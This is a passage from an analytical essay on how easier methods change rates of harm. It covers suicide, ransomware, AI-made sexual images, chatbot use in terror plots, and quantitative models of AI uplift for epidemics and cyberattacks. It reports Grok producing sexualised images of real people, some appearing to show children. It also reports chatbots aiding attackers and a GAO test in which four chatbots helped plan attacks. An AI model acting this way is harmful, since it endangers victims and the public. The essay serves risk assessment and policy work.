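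If nobody had switched to another method, the total number of suicides would have fallen by about 2,300. It fell by about 2,000, so roughly one gas suicide in eight seems to have been replaced by another kind. This estimate assumes that suicides by other methods would otherwise have stayed constant. They might well have increased, because suicide was rising in most other European countries, and in that case even fewer people switched.

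Some people at the time credited the Samaritans, a charity whose volunteers listen to people in distress. But when Jennings, Barraclough and Moss (1978) compared towns that had a branch with similar towns that had none, they found no difference in suicide rates.

David Gunnell and colleagues, in *The impact of pesticide regulations on suicide in Sri Lanka* (2007), found that the country's suicide rate rose eightfold between 1950 and 1995, to 47 per 100,000 people, during a period when pesticides became common in farming households. The government banned the most toxic products in the 1990s, and by 2005 the rate had halved. There were almost 20,000 fewer suicides in the decade after 1995 than in the decade before. Trends in unemployment, divorce, alcohol misuse and the civil war did not match the fall. Hospital admissions for poisoning did not fall in the same way, so the bans seem to have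 worked mainly by making attempts less deadly rather than less frequent.

Suicidal crises often pass, which helps explain why a small obstacle can have a large effect. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002) reviewed studies of people treated in hospital for self-harm and found that about 7% had died by suicide after more than nine years. Many people who seem determined during a crisis will not try again, or will survive because the method at hand is less lethal.

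This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to prevent mass violence with modest barriers, but mass violence is different. A terrorist may plan for months, so a delay of a few days is less likely to change the plan. Terrorists also want to affect other people, and several methods may do that, so they have more reason to switch. Those who switch to a less deadly weapon will still kill fewer people.

When thousands of people are at risk of suicide, a barrier that stops nine out of ten attempts saves thousands of lives. If ten groups were trying to start an epidemic, stopping nine would greatly reduce the danger, but the tenth could still kill millions. The British case also shows only the effect of adding an obstacle. Removing one may not have an equal and opposite effect, because people who have never considered a method don't necessarily take it up when it becomes easier.

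### Ransomware and fake sexual images

Harm can grow very fast when the motive is common. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Around 2015, criminal developers began to offer it as a service. They wrote the software and ran the payment sites, while less skilled affiliates broke into computers and gave the developers a share of the ransom. The analysis firm Chainalysis traced about $220 million in ransom payments for 2019 and $1.25 billion for 2023.

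Easier software was only one cause of the growth in ransomware. Cryptocurrency made ransoms easier to collect, Russia rarely prosecuted gangs that attacked foreigners, and criminals learned to choose richer victims and threaten to publish stolen data. Ransom payments fell by 35% in 2024, to about $814 million, as police disrupted large gangs and more victims refused to pay. There was still no shortage of willing criminals, since gangs named more victims online that year than in any year before.

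Records from LockBit, once the largest of these services, show that many barriers remained. Britain's National Crime Agency, which led a police operation against it in 2024, identified 194 affiliates. Of these, 148 had prepared attacks and 119 had negotiated with victims, but no more than 80 appeared to have received a ransom, so well over half appeared to have paid to join and earned nothing. Selling the software as a service brought in many more people, and although most of them failed at some other step, there were enough attempts for the business to grow.

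Making a convincing picture was almost the only difficult step in producing fake sexual images. People could do it with photo-editing software long before AI, but it took skill and time. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open AI models added considerable risk in this area, and later figures support that judgment. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, discovered 13 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The total depends partly on where its analysts look, but it is hard to explain a 260-fold increase that way. Video generators became much more realistic within about a year, which removed an obstacle that had held back nearly everyone.

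An even more abrupt change occurred on the social network X around the end of 2025, when users found that they could get its AI system, Grok, to undress people in photographs that others had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear, and some of the images may have shown people who consented or did not exist. Even if only a tenth of the images were abusive, that would be about 300,000.

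The tool was free, took seconds to use and was part of an app that people already had open. Many users probably had no plan to harm anyone until they saw others doing it, so imitation and ease both contributed, as they did with vehicle attacks. Unlike a vehicle attack, making a picture took almost no effort and seemed to carry little risk of punishment.

### AI in violent plots

People who plan violence have also begun to use chatbots. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It analyzes twelve violent plots in which chatbots gave some support and leaves out the much more common use of AI for propaganda.

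Three attacks from 2025 give an idea of that support. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, discusses chatbot use in all three. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI said the answers contained only public information. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs had also used a chatbot to look up explosives, according to the FBI. In Pirkkala, Finland, a 16-year-old who stabbed three girls at his school had used one to prepare. Both bombers died and killed nobody else, and the three girls survived.

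In these cases, AI seems to have been mainly a faster way to look up information about kinds of attack that people carried out long before chatbots existed. No public evidence shows that any of the three would have given up without it. But outsiders rarely see the full conversations, and a chatbot could also make a difference by encouraging someone or helping them past a setback, which would be hard to detect afterwards.

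The number of plots that involve AI can rise without an increase in the total number of plots. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, describe a surge in plotters' use of AI. If half of all plotters consult a chatbot because half of everybody does, the share of plots involving AI will go from zero to 50% without any additional attacks.

Total terrorist attacks in the European Union have gone down. EconoTimes' *EU Reports Find Younger Terror Suspects, Unprecedented AI Propaganda Use* gives 120 incidents in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports 45 in 2025, about half of which failed or were foiled, and six deaths. The fall is less reassuring than it looks because separatist attacks, mostly in Corsica, dropped from 70 in 2023 to very few in 2024, while jihadist attacks rose from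 14 to 24 and stayed at 24 in 2025. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that security services regard the threat as persistent rather than fundamentally transformed.

Other changes make it harder to isolate AI's effect. Cook describes a growing number of violent acts over the past two to three years by teenagers seeking status in online communities that celebrate violence for its own sake. About a third of the people arrested for terrorism in the EU in 2025 were under 18. Chatbots spread over the same years, so even a clear rise in attacks by young people would not show that AI caused it.

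In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) think people often overstate the danger. They find that AI can make propaganda and research more efficient, but see little evidence that it has made terrorists much better at attacking. Terrorists have historically been quick to adopt new means of communication, such as television and social media, and slow to adopt advanced weapons. They turned to knives and vehicles while governments worried about terrorist cyberattacks. Glazzard and his co-authors also warn that preparing for imagined catastrophes takes money and attention from ordinary counterterrorism.

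Their historical argument is convincing about what most terrorists will do next year. It is weaker on biological and chemical weapons, because they attribute the rare use of these weapons largely to the difficulty of making and deploying them, which a tool could reduce.

Evidence from Nigeria suggests that armed groups can adopt AI enthusiastically without changing what they do. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the jihadist group Boko Haram uses AI in its fighting and daily operations. Militants she interviewed said they used it a lot. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction asked AI how to copy a film stunt by jumping over trenches on motorcycles. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump. Juelich calls the group's use of AI conventional so far, but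 some former members told her that the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons.

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got four popular chatbots to help plan attacks, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November. Their test shows that such help is available, but not how often people who intend to carry out an attack ask for it.

### What the response depends on

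Across these cases, the response to an easier method seems to depend on how many people have a motive, how good their alternatives are, and how much persistence the act still requires. As a rough formula:

**extra acts = people with the motive × share with no good substitute × share who would see it through**

The numbers in this table are invented, but their relative sizes fit the cases.

| Newly easy act | People with the motive | No good substitute | Would see it through | Extra acts |
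|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a fake sexual image | 1,000,000 | 90% | 90% | 810,000 |
| Shooting someone with a printed gun | 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| Starting an epidemic | 100 | 20% | 4% | 0.8 |

The formula explains why the same fall in difficulty could have almost no effect on shootings and a very large one on fake images. Ransomware would come between them, because greed is common but most affiliates gave up or failed. Vehicle attacks fit less well, because neither the difficulty nor the alternatives changed much between 2010 and 2017. Nearly all of the rise in attacks must have come from a rise in the number of people who wanted to attack in that way, so a forecast that treated this number as fixed would have missed the wave.

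The same applies to the last row. Suppose a tool shortened the work so much that 32% of people finished it instead of 4%. The number of extra attempts completed would rise from 0.8 to 6.4. If a widely reported attack also made ten times as many people want to imitate it, the number would rise to 64. Either change would be serious alone, but they multiply together because imitation spreads fastest when the method is easy. Vehicles were an easy method for decades before an attack made it famous, whereas a first success with disease might come just as the work was becoming easier, leaving little time to respond before others tried.

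## Estimating the expected harm from a new capability

To estimate how much harm a new tool would add, an analyst has to combine the number of capable people with their intent, the barriers that remain and the damage a success would do. Righetti does this for epidemics started by lone actors by multiplying six factors:

**expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × rate of intent × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic**

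He estimates the first four factors separately for three groups with different levels of education. The table gives his central values and the ranges he thinks have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
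| Operational success | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Intent per million people a year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
| Chance of an epidemic after a release | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) |

The first row includes only people who could afford the equipment. Righetti multiplied American figures on degrees and wealth by about four to get a global estimate.

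Laboratory success is the chance that someone who makes a serious attempt could build a known virus, given a working laboratory and no risk of arrest. Experts disagree widely about this chance. One assessment put it at 0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled individuals, while the median answers to a later survey imply about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biology PhDs.

Operational success is the chance that a person who could do the laboratory work would also get the materials, avoid detection and release the virus. The best comparisons give different success rates. Of 48 recorded attempts by individuals to obtain a biological agent, ten succeeded, compared with 18 of 23 large heists. Righetti reasons that anyone who can manage the laboratory work is probably unusually capable, and should do better than an average novice at the other steps. In his text he puts the rate at 50%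 after this adjustment, but in his tables he uses 26% for everyone without a PhD.

The 20% chance of an epidemic comes from three rough guesses. He gives a 40% chance that at least one known virus within reach could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker would pick such a virus, and an 80% chance that it would then spread. These multiply to 16%, which he rounds up. The 40% reflects uncertainty about whether such a virus exists, while the other two guesses describe chance in a particular attack. The model therefore averages two cases: one in which no such virus exists and every attack of this kind fails, and one in which such a virus exists and about 40% of releases cause an epidemic.

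He bases his estimate of deaths on past natural epidemics, and it ranges from about 100,000 to 10 million, somewhat below the toll of COVID-19.

### What the AI scenario changes

Righetti then imagines an AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work within three months from 1% to 11%. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates at 7 out of 9 on average. In an earlier RAND study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5. He assumes nobody has added new safeguards in response.

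Such a system would probably help other people too, so he doubles laboratory success among PhDs to 40% and raises it to 1% among people without a science degree. He also doubles the rate of intent in the two less trained groups, because more people might try something that is more likely to work. He leaves operational success unchanged. The system would help with planning, but the newcomers would probably be less capable than the few who could have managed without AI, and he assumes that these effects roughly cancel out.

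Multiplying the central values gives these results:

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people, baseline | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 | 97,500 |
| Attacks a year, baseline | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 0.0077 |
| Capable people, with AI | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1,131,000 |
| Attacks a year, with AI | 0.0117 | 0.0343 | 0.0104 | 0.0564 |

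At these rates, somebody would release a virus about once every 130 years without the AI system and once every 18 years with it. If a fifth of releases cause an epidemic, the system raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.1%.

Righetti calculated his own totals with a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values together. His totals are close to those in the table. In the simulation, AI raises the number of capable people elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

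The risk grows less than the number of capable people because nearly all the people the AI system makes capable belong to groups with much lower rates of intent than PhDs. Even after those rates double, average intent among capable people falls from 0.079 to 0.050 per million a year. PhDs account for about three quarters of the attacks in the baseline, and the system only doubles the number of them who are capable.

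In a further scenario, AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. The number of capable people stays the same, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from about 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths increase from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. Most of that increase comes from the assumption that an epidemic would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

### Medians and means

Righetti's published totals don't match the product of his probabilities and death tolls. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths comes to 3,750 expected deaths a year, but he reports 2,000. In the AI scenario, the same calculation gives about 26,000, but he reports 14,000. He doesn't explain the gap, but it is probably because his ranges are lopsided.

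Suppose that two independent unknown quantities are each equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100. Each has a median of 10 and a mean of 37. Their product has a median of 100 and a mean of 1,369. Multiplying the median of one by the mean of the other gives 370, which is neither the median nor the mean of the product.

His central values seem to mix medians and means in this way. The rate of intent for PhDs, 0.3, is ten times the bottom of its range and a tenth of the top, as a median would be. The equivalent midpoint for deaths is 1 million, but his 2.5 million is close to the mean for a range of that shape. A 0.15% chance of 1 million deaths comes to 1,500, which is much closer to his 2,000.

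The caption to his main chart indicates that 2,000 and 14,000 are medians of the simulated results. Expected harm is a mean, which is higher than the median in a distribution this lopsided. If the results follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), as he assumes for several of the factors, the means are about four times the medians. Expected deaths would then be around 8,000 a year in the baseline and 58,000 in the AI scenario, so AI would add about 50,000 a year instead of the 12,000 in his summary.

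### Time as a barrier

Righetti's figures on persistence imply that, among would-be attackers who put in at least a month, the share still trying after *t* months is roughly 1/*t*. About half give up whenever the time required doubles, so a tool can increase the danger just by saving time.

He has no separate term for persistence and includes it in laboratory success. The survey's median respondent gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of success after three months of work, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Combining these answers with his persistence rates gives almost exactly the 1% in his model:

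| When the person gives up | Share of those who start | Chance of success | Contribution to overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 3 months | 68% | near zero | near zero |
| Between 3 and 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| Between 6 and 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| After 12 months or never | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |
| All | 100% | | 0.97% |

More than half of the expected successes come from the 8% who last a year. Now suppose a tool lets everyone do six months of work in three, and twelve months of work in six. The overall success rate doubles to about 1.9%.

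Righetti gives a simpler example. Of ten people, eight will work for one month and two will work for three. One month allows a single attempt with a 10% chance of success, while three months allow three attempts with a combined chance of 50%. The expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8. If AI lets everyone fit three attempts into the first month, the expected number rises to 10 × 0.5 = 5.

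By the same figures, the success rate among graduates would be only 8% if everyone who lasted a year succeeded and nobody else did. To raise it to 11%, an AI system would have to make success likely for many people who would otherwise have given up within months.

The evidence for these rates is indirect. Many of the plots behind them ended in arrests, so attackers may be more persistent than the figures suggest. But people who give up after a few weeks rarely appear in any record, which would make attackers look more persistent than they are. Righetti also compared his estimates with studies of dieting, gym membership and New Year's resolutions. In one diet study, fewer than half of the participants remained after six months. He uses such figures only as a sanity check, since a person planning mass murder may be much more determined than a dieter, or may find the work much harder.

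### How close AI has come to the trigger

In the Active Site trial of 2025, which resembled the laboratory test in the scenario, novices with AI did 1.4 percentage points worse than those without it, a result far from the trigger. Allowing for chance, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between nine points worse and seven points better, a range that excludes a ten-point improvement.

The trial is an imperfect match for the scenario. Most participants were undergraduates who had up to eight weeks, whereas the scenario has graduates working for three months on one continuous project. AI models have also improved since the trial, so it can't show whether the systems of late 2026 would pass the test.

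AI can also add to the risk without reaching the trigger. In Righetti's model, each extra percentage point of laboratory success among graduates adds 52,000 capable people and about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, even if intent stays the same. An improvement of seven points, which the trial could not rule out, would raise that chance from 0.15% to 0.37%. A government that treated ten points as the line between safe and dangerous would ignore this increase.

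A trial result may also exaggerate the change. Righetti uses the full ten-point gain in his model, although people in a trial have a reason to stay for three months and only about a third of would-be attackers would last that long. If 11% of those who worked for three months succeeded, the success rate among everyone who started would be lower, unless those who continued beyond three months did much better.

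The baseline is also uncertain. The model assumes a 1% success rate for graduates without AI, but 6.6% of the trial participants who had only the internet completed the core tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the trial's tasks were simpler than the real work. If the true baseline were 6.6%, the yearly chance of an epidemic without AI would be about 0.33%, twice Righetti's estimate, and raising the success rate by ten percentage points would multiply that chance by a smaller factor than it would from a 1% baseline.

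### Where the uncertainty comes from

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own values for each factor. Their combined medians were somewhat lower than Righetti's in the AI scenario:

| | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
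| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The panel included people with different views, among them Kathleen Vogel, who has long argued that threat assessments neglect tacit knowledge. But the reviewers read the draft's estimates and reasoning before giving their own, so their agreement is weaker support than 11 independent estimates would be. They also disagreed more than the medians show. For several factors, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's.

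Among the six experts alone, the median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but the median estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. One person could hardly believe both unless they thought AI would make epidemics much milder. The group's medians can show this pattern because a different expert may be in the middle for each estimate.

The reviewers became less certain with each step from capability to harm. Their range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, about 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and about 1,000 for deaths.

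Righetti's ranges for science graduates are widest for intent and deaths, where the top of the range is 100 times the bottom. The top is 40 times the bottom for laboratory success, seven times for operational success, and four times for both the number of people and the chance of an epidemic. If the factors are independent and roughly lognormal, intent and deaths each account for about a third of the total uncertainty about attacks by graduates, and laboratory success accounts for about a fifth. Together, intent and deaths account for an even larger share of the uncertainty for PhDs.

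Better laboratory trials would therefore leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. They could show whether AI has made people more capable, but would provide little evidence about how many of those people want to start an epidemic or how many deaths an epidemic would cause.

The expected death tolls depend heavily on the rate of intent. If the true rates were ten times lower in every group (the bottom of Righetti's range for PhDs and science graduates), expected deaths would be about 200 a year in the baseline and 1,400 in the AI scenario. AI would then add about 1,200 deaths a year instead of 12,000. The elevenfold rise in capable people and the sevenfold rise in risk would not change, so these ratios are more reliable than the death tolls.

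### Cyberattacks

Cybercrime is a better place to test this kind of model because attacks happen every day and leave records. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple fraud by amateurs to operations by states. Following the team's general method, each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. The team first estimated these factors without AI, using threat reports and past cases, and then asked how they would change as AI systems scored higher on two tests of hacking skill.

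For the risk model of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and revised their answers. For the other eight risk models, language models simulating experts gave the estimates, and a human expert checked them for implausible values. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human experts, but often expected AI to have less effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The human experts also disagreed most about these quantities.

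In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm. No single factor was mainly responsible. The increase came from changes in the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage they did, in proportions that varied by type of attack. AI did not consistently help beginners more than skilled attackers, or the reverse.

Modest changes in all four factors can produce a large change in expected harm. If AI increased each factor by half, expected harm would grow about fivefold (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.1). An assessment that considered only the chance of success would put the increase at 50%. Righetti's model has no separate term for repeated attacks, which makes sense for a project that takes months and may happen once in a lifetime.

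Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Most of the estimates of AI's effect came from language models, and a score on a hacking test is only indirect evidence of what criminals will do. Their finding that all four factors matter is more useful than any of the totals.

### Thresholds in money and lives

Laws and company policies increasingly refer to specific amounts of harm, which can be compared with a model's expected harm. Righetti values each death at $8.75 million, a figure the US disaster agency FEMA uses in cost-benefit analysis. At that value, the 12,000 deaths a year that AI adds in his scenario amount to about $100 billion. He concludes that this would count as severe harm under OpenAI's safety framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If rates of intent were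 ten times lower, AI would add about 1,200 deaths a year, or $10.5 billion in harm, which would probably not count as severe.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from July 2026, applies the same idea to cybercrime. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divides this among ten kinds of attack. It then estimates what criminals would add if anyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026. In the case of stolen passwords, the paper assumes 80 million attacks a year without AI and 20% more with it. If 12% of the extra attacks succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is:

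80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

The added harm for all ten kinds totals $67.9 billion a year. The paper compares this with a reference level of $1 billion, taken from laws in California and New York that define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Even at the low end of the range for global cybercrime, the added harm would be $13.6 billion.

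The comparison is loose because California's figure applies to a single incident, whereas $67.9 billion is the total for a year of attacks, most of them small. About 73% of that total comes from common crimes such as password theft and business email fraud. Exceeding the reference level therefore doesn't mean that any one attack would be a catastrophe, and a society might reasonably respond differently to a million small frauds than to one attack on a power grid.

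The paper also doesn't count any benefit from AI that helps defenders. If such AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. But the paper assumes that AI doesn't change existing attacks. If AI raised the success rate of the original 80 million password attacks from 10% to 12%, that alone would add $16 billion.

All the inputs that describe AI's effect are illustrative, and some conflict. For attacks on large companies' networks, the paper uses a 60% chance of success because Mythos Preview completed six of ten simulated attacks. The paper also lists a chance of success for each stage of such an attack, taken from Murray and colleagues' model of ransomware against smaller businesses. These chances multiply to 8.4%. Using 8.4% instead of 60% would reduce the total to about $52 billion, which is still far above the reference level,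 so this conflict doesn't change the finding about unrestricted access.

The estimates for restricted access are more fragile. The paper puts the added harm at $0.32 billion a year if a company gives the model only to customers it has checked, which is below the $1 billion reference level. But this depends on the checks excluding over 99% of the low-skilled criminals who would otherwise use the model, and the paper has no measurements to support that. To stay below the reference level, a company would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be with no restrictions, and an auditor could test whether it had.

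*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes no number for biology. Nobody can check a risk model against past attacks if no comparable attack has succeeded, and the paper finds no AI test that is still hard enough, has been widely validated and covers the whole process. Righetti faced the same gaps in the evidence and filled them with judgement. His estimate helps show which assumptions matter, but a rule that restricted an AI model at $100 billion of expected harm would depend largely on a guess about intent.

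### Attackers who adapt

Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox (2011) raised a more basic objection to estimating terrorism risk this way. Engineers can assign a fixed probability to the failure of a valve, but terrorists choose their methods and targets, partly in response to what they learn about the defences. A probability that was accurate when an analyst estimated it can become wrong because somebody acted on it.

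Suppose that attackers can use one method with a 20% chance of success or another with a 15% chance, and all of them use the first. If the first method were blocked, they would switch to the second, and their chance of success would fall only to 15%. A model that assumes attackers never change methods would wrongly predict a fall to zero. If a new tool instead raised the second method's chance to 30%, attackers would switch to it and their chance of success would rise by half. The same model would show no increase, because nobody was using that method before.

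Righetti allows for adaptation only by doubling intent among the less trained, and he has little evidence for that number. With his other central values unchanged, the results for different responses would be:

| Intent among people without a PhD | Yearly chance of an epidemic with AI | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.7% | 4 |
| Doubled, as Righetti assumes | 1.1% | 7 |
| Ten times as high | 4.7% | 31 |

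The finding that risk grows less than capability thus depends on how much intent rises among the less trained. If it rose by a factor of more than about three and a half, the risk would grow faster than the number of capable people. A famous attack or a widely shared success could cause such a rise, and no test of an AI system would reveal it in advance.

Murray and colleagues defend explicit numbers by arguing that such numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. This is a good reason to prefer numbers to verbal judgements, because a phrase such as "a serious risk" also depends on assumptions about how attackers will behave, but leaves them unstated. Righetti published his model as an online calculator, so critics can replace any of his values and see how the result changes.

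The reply doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. An analyst also can't answer Brown and Cox just by widening the ranges, because attackers' choices depend on one another and on what defenders do. Answering them would take a model in which the rate of intent changes with the chance of success, and there is hardly any evidence for building one for biological attacks. The table shows that two people who agreed on every other factor could still disagree sevenfold about the danger if one expected no change in intent and the other expected a tenfold rise.

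## How to reason about rare events with very large losses

Petty fraud happens every day, so its expected harm is fairly easy to estimate. Nearly all the expected harm from a deliberate epidemic comes from events nobody has yet seen, so analysts have to infer it from smaller events, from the absence of large ones, or from an argument about what is possible. They also disagree about how much a society should spend to reduce tail risk, the part of a risk that comes from very unlikely, very large outcomes.

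### Heavy tails

Most adults are close to average height, and nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else. Some other quantities have a heavy tail, which means that values many times the average occur often enough to matter. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) gives the example of the 600 largest American cities, whose average population in 2000 was about 166,000. If city sizes had followed a bell curve with the same average, the largest would have had about 780,000 people, but New York had eight million.

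Clauset and colleagues found a similar pattern in terrorism. In their data, 9,101 attacks since 1968 had killed at least one person, and the average was 4.35 deaths. The attack on New York on September 11, 2001 killed 2,749. Among attacks with at least 12 deaths, the frequency of an attack that kills *x* people closely followed a power law:

**P(x) ∝ x^−2.38**

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent, 2.38, determines how quickly attacks become rarer as the number of deaths rises. An attack with twice as many deaths is about five times as rare, because 2^2.38 is 5.2. For attacks of *at least* a given size, the exponent is smaller by 1, so attacks with at least ten times as many deaths are 10^1.38, or 24, times as rare. That ratio is the same from 20 to 200 deaths as from 200 to 2,000. Clauset and colleagues therefore saw no statistical reason to treat September 11 as a different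 kind of event from smaller attacks.

A power law with an exponent between 2 and 3 has a finite average but an infinite variance (the usual measure of spread), so the average of past events approaches the true average very slowly. On the fitted curve, the median attack in the tail kills about 20 people and the mean is about 44. The deadliest 1% of these attacks cause about 28% of the deaths. If a few decades happened to include none of the deadliest attacks, terrorism would look much less dangerous than it was.

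In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimated how likely an attack as deadly as September 11 had been. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed the September 11 attack on New York, and fitted curves to the larger attacks that remained. They repeated this on thousands of random resamples to see how much the answer depended on which attacks were in the record. With a power law, the chance that any one attack kills at least 2,749 people was about 1 in 37,000, which gives about a 30% chance of at least one such attack over the whole period, though other curves gave different estimates.

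| Curve fitted to the larger attacks | Chance of an attack as large as New York's, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, from ten deaths upwards | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, with the starting point also estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

The last two curves have thinner tails than a power law. The 2007 paper had rejected the lognormal, but the 2013 analysis of the tail did not establish which curve was right. The largest attack left in the data had killed about 500 people, so every estimate required extending a curve to an event more than five times as large. Even so, no estimate was close to zero. September 11 was unusual, but the earlier record gave no reason to think it nearly impossible.

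Clauset and Woodard also forecast a 19–46% chance of another attack that large from 2012 to 2021 if the world had 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and a 4–12% chance if it had 400. None occurred, which is weak evidence against the forecast, because it gave a 54–81% chance of none even at the higher rate. The forecast assumed that the process behind terrorism would stay the same, which they thought unlikely over long periods.

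Extending the curve further shows the limits of the method. A 30% chance over 40 years is about 0.9% a year. On the same power law, the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 10,000 people is about 0.15%. This matches Righetti's baseline for an epidemic started by a lone actor only by coincidence. For a million deaths, the power law gives about 1 in 400,000 a year, while his model gives something like 1 in 1,300. The curve was fitted mostly to bombings and shootings, so it contains no information about weapons that copy themselves, as pathogens do.

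### What a quiet record proves

People who doubt the danger often point out that such an event has never happened. The strength of that evidence depends on how often we would expect one. If the yearly chance of an event is *p*, the chance of 80 years without one is (1 − *p*)^80. This is 89% if *p* is 0.15%, and 45% if *p* is 1%.

Eighty years without an event are therefore about twice as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 66%. If they had thought the higher rate three times as likely, they should still favour the higher rate by three to two. After about 350 years without an event, the evidence would favour the lower rate by twenty to one.

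Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to find the highest rate that such a record leaves plausible. If nothing has happened in *n* years, the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance is roughly:

**3 ÷ n**

The rule works because the chance of seeing no events in *n* years is about e^(−*np*) when the annual probability is *p*, and this falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After 80 years without an event, the upper bound on the annual probability is 3.75%, or about one event every 27 years. Ruling out a probability of 1% would take 300 years without an event, and ruling out 0.15% would take 2,000.

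*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a comment on Clauset and Woodard's paper, gives a historical example. In 1864, no American president had been killed in office, so a forecaster who relied only on the record would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years, but there were three. The rule of three would have done better, since 75 years without an assassination are consistent with a rate as high as 4% a year, or 1.6 assassinations over the next 40 years.

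The same comment points out that terrorist attacks tend to come in clusters. If they do, long gaps between attacks are common even when the average rate is fairly high, so a quiet record is even weaker evidence that the risk is low.

Past decades also can't show how much AI raises the risk. In Righetti's model, the yearly chance is 0.15% without a powerful AI system and 1% with one, so decades without such a system can only be evidence about the first number. The first few years with one wouldn't settle much either, because five years without an event would have a probability of 99% at the lower rate and 95% at the higher one.

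### When the argument itself may be wrong

Since the record can't establish that a risk is very small, anyone who believes that it is must rely on an argument, such as that no amateur could ever do the laboratory work. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation of this kind gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

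**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

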